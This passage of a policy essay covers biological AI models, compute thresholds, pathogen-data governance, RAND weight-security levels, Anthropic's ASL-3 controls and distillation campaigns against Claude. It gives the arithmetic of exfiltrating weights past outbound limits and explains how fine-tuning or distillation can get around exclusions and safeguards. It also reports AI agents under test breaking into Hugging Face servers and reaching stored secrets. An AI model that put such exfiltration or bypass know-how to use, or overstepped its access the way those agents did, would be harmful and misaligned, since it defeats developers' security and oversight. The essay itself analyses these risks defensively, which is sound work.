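Arc published the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the training data. By March 2026, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the dataset more than 48,000 times. Brixi and colleagues warned in the preprint that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion of virus genomes. Independent researchers later found that further training could partly undo the exclusion.

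This shouldn't be surprising, because anyone who downloads Evo 2 gets a model that has already learned how genomes work in general, through several months of training on 2,000 processors. It lacks a comparatively small body of specialised data. *Deep Ignorance* suggested that filtering can remain effective for a while when the missing text is hard to collect, but biologists have long shared genomes in standard formats through public databases, so that obstacle is weaker here.

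The exclusion still helps, because an attacker has to do that training first. This probably stops casual misuse, but it protects much less against the competent groups that Moulange and colleagues worried about.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore also test what the model can do after plausible further training. *The time window before biological AI spreads* similarly recommends that evaluations during the embargo period, when a model exists but is not yet public, account for what the model might gain from additional biological data. Closed datasets make this difficult, because outsiders cannot tell what a company or a state could add from its own collections.

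The developer could instead host the model and control who may fine-tune it. Arc would have lost a lot by doing this. One outside group compressed Evo 2 into a model for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, which cut the time and memory needed for later uses by a factor of 500. The phage designs also depended on fine-tuning. A host could let approved users do some of this work, but it would have to judge each project, and a university laboratory is much less equipped to do that than a large AI company.

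### Why compute thresholds fit badly

With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the full version of Evo 2 took

6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also the figure in the preprint. It is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about a forty-fourth of the 10²⁶ in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023. That order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeds it about 22 times over. Crossing the line would have obliged the developer to report to the government, without forbidding the training run, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release.

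The table compares several biological models with the 10²³ line. The figure for RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein shapes, comes from Moulange and colleagues, and the figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the formula. Brixi and colleagues estimated the others.

| Model | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 130 million | at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.004 |
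| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10²² | 0.94 |
| xTrimo, largest version | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²³ | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| Evo 2, full version | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 |

The smaller Evo 2 model falls just under the threshold. Its developers call it the 7B model, and a regulator who used that rounded number instead of the exact 6.5 billion parameters would put it just over. Any threshold has borderline cases, but this one shows that the threshold has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

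The more basic problem is that a count of operations does not depend on what the training data contains. If Arc had included the virus genomes and trained for the same number of tokens, the total would have been the same. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological models depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computation, and suspects that this is even truer of the abilities relevant to misuse. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on eight processors that were already old in 2023, and cost about $10,000. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

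Fine-tuning makes this problem worse. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 models, about one in five, started from someone else's model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2, a family of protein models. Because fine-tuning takes so little compute, a rule that counts only the new training would miss such models, but counting the original run as well would cover every harmless adaptation of Evo 2.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A handful of companies train the largest language models, and a regulator can find them easily. But universities in many countries produce most of the documented biological models, and they often have little money for compliance.

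In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They think American officials settled on computation because they could measure it, then lost sight of the harms it was supposed to stand for. They would rather test what a system can do. That seems right as a basis for restrictions in biology, although it leaves open which of a thousand models to test. A threshold like 10²³ might still help with that choice by picking out a few large, general models on which many people will build, and a duty to report places little burden on their developers.

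### Grading the data

If the data determines what a biological model can do, it may make more sense to control the data. Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and their colleagues proposed this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). The idea grew out of a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed limits on their own recombinant DNA experiments (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, 2026).

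The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type of data is expected to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. Restrictions become stricter with each level, and newly created pathogen data has its own procedure. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict only a narrow set of data, leave access open in almost all fields, and reassess the restrictions regularly.

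A genome records the order of nucleotides, but learning what a change to it does usually requires making the change and measuring the result, which is slow and expensive. Such measurements are scarce, which still limits biological models. New measurements are also easier to control than old genomes, since nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have already copied. Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, therefore emphasises the very large datasets that researchers will generate in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls limited to human pathogens would be enough.

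*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the University of Virginia, finds the case for graded access compelling but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. In January 2020, researchers openly published the new virus's genome, and vaccine developers started work within days. If a committee had first needed to assign the genome a level, or each laboratory had needed approval to see it, the delay could have led to many deaths.

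A scheme could exempt the genomes of viruses that are already spreading, since an attacker gains little from data on a virus that anyone can catch. But early in an outbreak, nobody knows how far the virus will spread, and measurements of its mutations soon become useful for public health as well. The default access level for new data therefore matters a lot, as does how quickly someone can change it. Restricting dangerous data after releasing it would be pointless, because people would already have copies. If new data were restricted by default, staff would need to be able to approve requests within hours.

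Controlled sharing has some precedent. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept terms, and 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey still used its data. Registering is much easier than proving a legitimate purpose, though, so this shows only that mild controls are compatible with active research.

Managed access can also apply to the finished tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter conditions for riskier tools. One of its examples is a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads, which helps vaccine developers but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to check users more strictly for riskier capabilities on its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform for data and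 biological AI tools. Users include researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, so the checks will have to work for laboratories unfamiliar to CEPI.

Data controls would be easier to run if public databases followed common rules, which they currently don't. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes American federal biological data as fragmented and ungoverned, with agencies using incompatible agreements, and proposes a single tiered framework to replace them. That framework would cover only one government's data. A laboratory abroad could still publish the same measurements, in which case the American restriction would mostly hinder Americans.

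## Keeping copies from being stolen: RAND's security levels and Claude Opus 4

Filtering and data controls limit what a model learns. If a developer trains a capable model and keeps its weights private, the capability can still spread if someone steals the weights. To prevent theft, the developer has to guard much more than a single file.

### Why one model means many copies

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Developers commonly divide them into groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the weights and trains on a different part of the data. The groups regularly pool their adjustments to the weights so that all the copies stay the same. The training program also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that the run can restart after a fault. As Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain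 AI, ordinary training therefore creates many copies on many chips.

More copies appear once the model is finished. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the service it sells over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. The internet service alone needs many copies, because each group of processors can answer only a limited number of people at once. Cloud companies own much of this hardware, so some copies are in buildings that the developer does not control.

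A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. These numbers are invented, and real sites share software and staff, so their failures are not independent, but each extra site still gives a thief another place to try.

In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It also cites a second, arguable case from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. LLaMA was far weaker than the models of 2026, so its leak is weak evidence of how much harm a stolen model could do. But it suggests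 that when a developer gives copies to outsiders, one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make the model public.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights. They found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as stealing a password or exploiting outdated software. A breach at the password company LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

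Attackers can also bribe or extort employees, get an agent hired, go through suppliers, or physically enter the site. Their methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to a military takeover of the site. A few methods are specific to AI, including distillation. Attackers can also target an additional copy of the model that has weaker protection, and RAND warns that good security elsewhere does not make up for this weakness.

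The experts then rated how feasible each route was for five types of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND used these ratings to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
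| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the company's network, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
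| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL5 was not achievable when RAND published the framework. RAND's researchers thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

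The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. They agreed that confidential computing was promising. With this technique, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so an intruder on the server could not read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

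The levels rest on expert judgement, because nobody has measured how often each type of attacker succeeds against a company at each level. They are still useful to a regulator or a company's board because they specify which attackers the security is meant to stop, and "strong security" means little without that.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to choose what kind of attacker to defend against. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model that crosses a capability threshold must have a corresponding set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, was similar to the CB-1 threshold that Anthropic used in 2026, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

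According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 capability threshold that the ordinary ASL-2 protections were sufficient. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tests for CBRN work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

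This seems sensible because Anthropic could drop unneeded protections later but could not recall stolen weights. Proof might have taken a long time to get. Even the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that same summer did not settle how much models help novices.

Some ASL-3 protections limit how the model is used, mainly classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, which at first covered only biological weapons. These don't restrict a stolen copy, so Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, employees must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need extra review, and decoy systems help expose intruders.

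Anthropic described one control as more specific to weights. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which works because the weights are so large.

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data

Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief would need about 13 minutes to send out that much data at 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 93 days, giving the security team that long to notice it.

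Any limit on outbound data has to leave room for a hosted model's answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second. An intruder who could disguise the weights as answers could get a terabyte out at that rate in about three days. Compressing the weights would make this faster. A small model's size gives it little protection, since the 16 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B would take only 36 hours even at 1 megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic called its own version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

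### Which attackers Anthropic left out

ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers, including activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It is also meant to prevent theft by employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover theft by state programmes that specifically target the company, or by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also does not cover theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. RAND's SL3 does not exclude such insiders, so ASL-3 is somewhat narrower despite the matching number.

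Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists. But a state that stole the weights would hold a copy that Anthropic could not protect, and it might share that copy or lose it to another thief. The model could then reach novices, and it would help them just as much as if they had stolen it themselves.

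Cloud companies are a harder case. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, access logs and simulated attacks. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was probably not enough. It argued that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand corporate espionage by those companies. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat.

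The policy can be read either way. It covers corporate espionage teams but not insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights, and people at a cloud company might fit both descriptions. The disagreement depends on how the policy defines "insider", which few people outside Anthropic would think to check.

### Commitments and incidents in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits on its own to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It recommends that, above certain thresholds, developers provide a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.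 But it promises only to "strive to advance" its industry recommendations, some of which the old policy had presented as unilateral commitments.

The minimum protection for the much stronger models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is therefore the standard that Anthropic introduced for Opus 4. The company may well do more in practice, but a minimum is more useful to outsiders than an intention because someone can check whether the company has met it.

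Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's security. Auditors reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made what the company called important suggestions, though Anthropic's report does not list them. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications, some of which required audits, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. These checks are useful, but a certificate for good general practice does not show that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal the weights, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's own claims for much of that assurance.

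In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the site's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys. Reaching secrets is not the same as taking model weights, but RAND lists exposed credentials as one way to get to the weights.

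The incident also makes it harder to choose which attacker to defend against. An AI agent starts inside the company with some legitimate access, as an employee does, and can try many routes without getting tired. RAND classifies attacks by the skill and resources behind them, so its scheme can include agents. But an agent's place in the scheme will change as models improve, and a company's own next model could make its security level inadequate.

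Public reports are a poor guide to how often leading models' weights have been stolen, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security, particularly against states. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years.

### Inventories, locations and proof of deletion

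Companies choose most of these measures themselves. A government could instead regulate the copies directly, starting by requiring the developer to keep an inventory of every complete set of weights, including checkpoints and fine-tuned or compressed versions. The inventory would record where each set is stored and who can access it.

RAND already recommends part of this at SL2, where the company monitors copies across its network and keeps them on a limited number of controlled systems. RAND calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other forms of security. A legal duty would add an inspector who could compare the records with the servers and ask why an old checkpoint still exists. Deleting old checkpoints could improve security at little loss to the company, because it has little use for many of them, while a thief might find one nearly as good as the finished model.

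States keep similar accounts of nuclear material, and an inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory of models can be correct about every declared copy and still omit a stolen one.

The government could also limit where copies are stored, for instance to approved data centres with a certain security level. Requiring a licence to send weights abroad is one such limit. These limits would give thieves fewer places to attack, but they would also prevent some customers from running a model on their own premises, which hospitals and government agencies may want to do for privacy.

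An alternative is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy is hard to use elsewhere. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of this idea as low, meaning that it lacks even working prototypes. They rated the readiness of weight security as medium, meaning that it still needs significant effort to put into practice.

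Proving that a model has been deleted is the hardest part. A government might decide that a model is too dangerous to exist and order its developer to destroy it, or two states might agree to destroy such models. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe a particular disk, but this would not show that no other disk holds the same file. In principle, tamper-proof logs kept since the start of training could account for every copy. Barnett argues that someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace of computation such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it controls the building. He concludes that verifiable deletion is "an unsolved problem".

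A hidden copy of a model could be useful to whoever kept it, because running a model takes so little hardware. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run. Authorities would therefore have to monitor even small clusters of chips to stop people from using hidden copies. Barnett argues that governments would do far better to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. His conclusion is consistent with the work of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has published several proposals for halting AI development. But a government with much milder aims would also struggle to delete every copy.

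A developer that deletes its spare checkpoints leaves thieves fewer copies to steal. Deletion is therefore worthwhile for a developer that wants to reduce its own risk, even though it cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted them.

### What strict security costs

The less demanding measures take some staff time and a little patience. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles when it activated ASL-3. It used Claude to help review routine code changes so that the new checks would not slow its engineers much.

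Higher security levels interfere with research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a restricted interface could let many more people work with a model without being able to copy it. The interface would probably be more of a burden for researchers who change the weights or study the model's internal activity than for people who only need its answers.

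Customers would also notice the effects, because a company that serves a model from fewer sites has less spare capacity when one fails. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A thief who learns these techniques can build a similar model with less computation, and sometimes a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The paper identifies 44 attack routes and recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Defending against the strongest states could require isolated buildings and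 restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these restrictions could slow safety work as well as other AI research.

How much security is worthwhile depends on the model. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies once the weights are public, and the same is partly true when a comparable open-weight model is available. For a private model whose main danger is that it helps novices, an inventory, fewer copies and SL3 protections probably provide most of the available safety. Security against states makes more sense for a model that would help a state directly, or whose theft by a state would probably lead to wider release. But some of the SL5 measures could take years to build, so a developer would have to start on them well before it knew whether its models would need them.

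## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Strong security protects a model's weights from theft, but a company that sells access to the model still has to send its answers to customers. A competitor can then train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

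### How a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each step in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from all of these probabilities. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

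L = − Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program averages this loss over many positions in many texts. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the less likely tokens have more influence.

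Suppose the teacher completes "the flask must be" by giving 70% to "sterile", 20% to "clean" and 10% to "dry". A student trained on these probabilities learns all three from this one position. But a customer of a hosted model normally receives only text, here probably the word "sterile". Distillation from a hosted model is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on collected answers, in which the student learns to give a high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. Each answer carries less information than the full set of probabilities, so the student would need many similar answers to learn that "clean" was a reasonable second choice.

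The teacher can also write new tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts to provide a signal for reinforcement learning. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can imitate the method as well as the result.

Even a small collection of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this and similar projects in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

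### What Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies accessed it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

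That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, over weeks or months. A busy programmer might send that many, so a cap on each account would probably have caught little. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of them sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning, and also used Claude to grade answers and to write replies on political subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic's list of targeted abilities does not include biology or weapons.

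Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

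The three companies had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. Moonshot later told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added four more companies and much larger numbers. The counts in the last column cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

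| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
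| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

Some of this traffic came from real users. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from third parties that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

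### What the answers can replace

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the February campaigns collected

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

which is less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B. On the same assumption, Alibaba's own campaign yielded about 300 billion tokens, or 0.8% of that corpus. Answers to long programming tasks may be much longer. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 trillion tokens, about 4%.

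So distillation on this scale is a poor substitute for pretraining. The student's developer still needs a large body of text and the chips to train on it. But 16 million exchanges are a lot of data for fine-tuning, about 1,500 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used. They can replace much of the work of writing demonstrations and practice tasks, and some of the trial and error that taught the teacher to reason.

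Estimates of how much distillation narrows the gap with the leading models come mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same base model with and without Claude's answers would be a better test. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gave no figures.

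Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, answers from Claude or its American rivals had been saving Zhipu time. However, the company released GLM-5.4 the same week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models about three or four times the size. If true, this would be a real engineering advance, though the older model may already have benefited from distillation.

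Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would mostly affect the updates Chinese companies release between flagship models, because those updates depend on training after pretraining. This fits the token estimate. Distillation seems to save a competent developer months of work on an existing model, but it does not make a leading developer of someone who lacks a good base model. A model trained by imitation also tends to remain less capable than the one it copies. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

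### Whether dangerous abilities pass to the student

If Claude refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a student model trained on its answers cannot learn the explanation from them. But the student may already have learned a good deal of biology in pretraining, and distillation can improve how well it uses that knowledge. Anthropic reports that in its own research a distilled model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic published no data with this claim, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or how much the student knew beforehand.

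The claim is plausible for some kinds of help. Better general reasoning might help a student model avoid errors like those that misled novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, or suggest why a culture had failed. It would help less with an experimental result that was missing from its training data. Distillation should therefore matter most for a student model pretrained on unfiltered data, and least for one whose developer had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

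A student model trained on Claude's answers does not automatically get Claude's safeguards, and filters that run on a provider's servers are not copied at all. The student could learn Claude's refusals if the collector kept them as training examples, but a company collecting good answers about programming has little reason to keep refusals about viruses. The student's developer has to build its own safeguards, and if it publishes the weights, users can remove those safeguards.

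There is better evidence that refusals protect the subject they cover. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable while preparing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, but they didn't protect other models. Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its employees thought those had weaker protection. Anthropic reported no attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users can reach.

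Deliberately distilling a CBRN-relevant ability would probably be harder. Zhipu built its cybersecurity tasks from public records of software flaws, and a program can often check whether a solution to such a task works. Checking an answer about growing a virus costs more because it takes laboratory work. A collector who didn't pay for that work would have to trust the teacher model, and some of its answers would be wrong.

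### The case for an ordinary technique

Distillation is common, and most of it is harmless. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is not illegal, according to the Reuters review, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their own terms of use when the purpose is to build a competing model. Fortune (2026) described the argument over the February disclosures as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

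China's Ministry of Commerce took up the same point in September. In a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models. In at least one reported case, cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained on illicitly obtained material themselves, such as pirated books. Beijing encourages the use of small distilled models in factories because they are cheap to run.

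This is a good defence of the technique, but it doesn't excuse fake identities, stolen credit cards or forwarding customers' conversations without telling them. It also doesn't settle the safety question, because the danger of a distilled model depends on its capabilities and safeguards, not on whether the teacher's owner agreed to the distillation. A model for inspecting car parts is harmless even if its developer broke someone's terms of use. A ban on unauthorised distillation would protect American companies' investment fairly directly, but would only indirectly prevent the spread of CBRN-relevant capabilities. Anthropic has an interest in both. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for action against industrial distillation.

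### What companies have done

Anthropic began in February by tightening checks on the educational, start-up and security-research accounts that distillers exploited most. By September, it was also asking some suspicious users to prove their identity, and tracing accounts back to an organisation so that it could ban them together. These checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts, but they do little to stop a company from buying transcripts from someone else, because the original user may have been a genuine customer.

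Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and further changes make the full text harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company also claimed a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

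That is a large reduction if it lasts, but the companies had been collecting a lot. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, a 90% reduction in Alibaba's campaign would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can measure only the collection it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

Zhipu's switch to a less protected model shows why providers need to cooperate. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation, The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If one company recognises a reseller's network, the others can close the network's accounts before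 distillers start collecting from their models. Distillers could still use a provider outside the arrangement.

### What governments have done

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

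On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as baseless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

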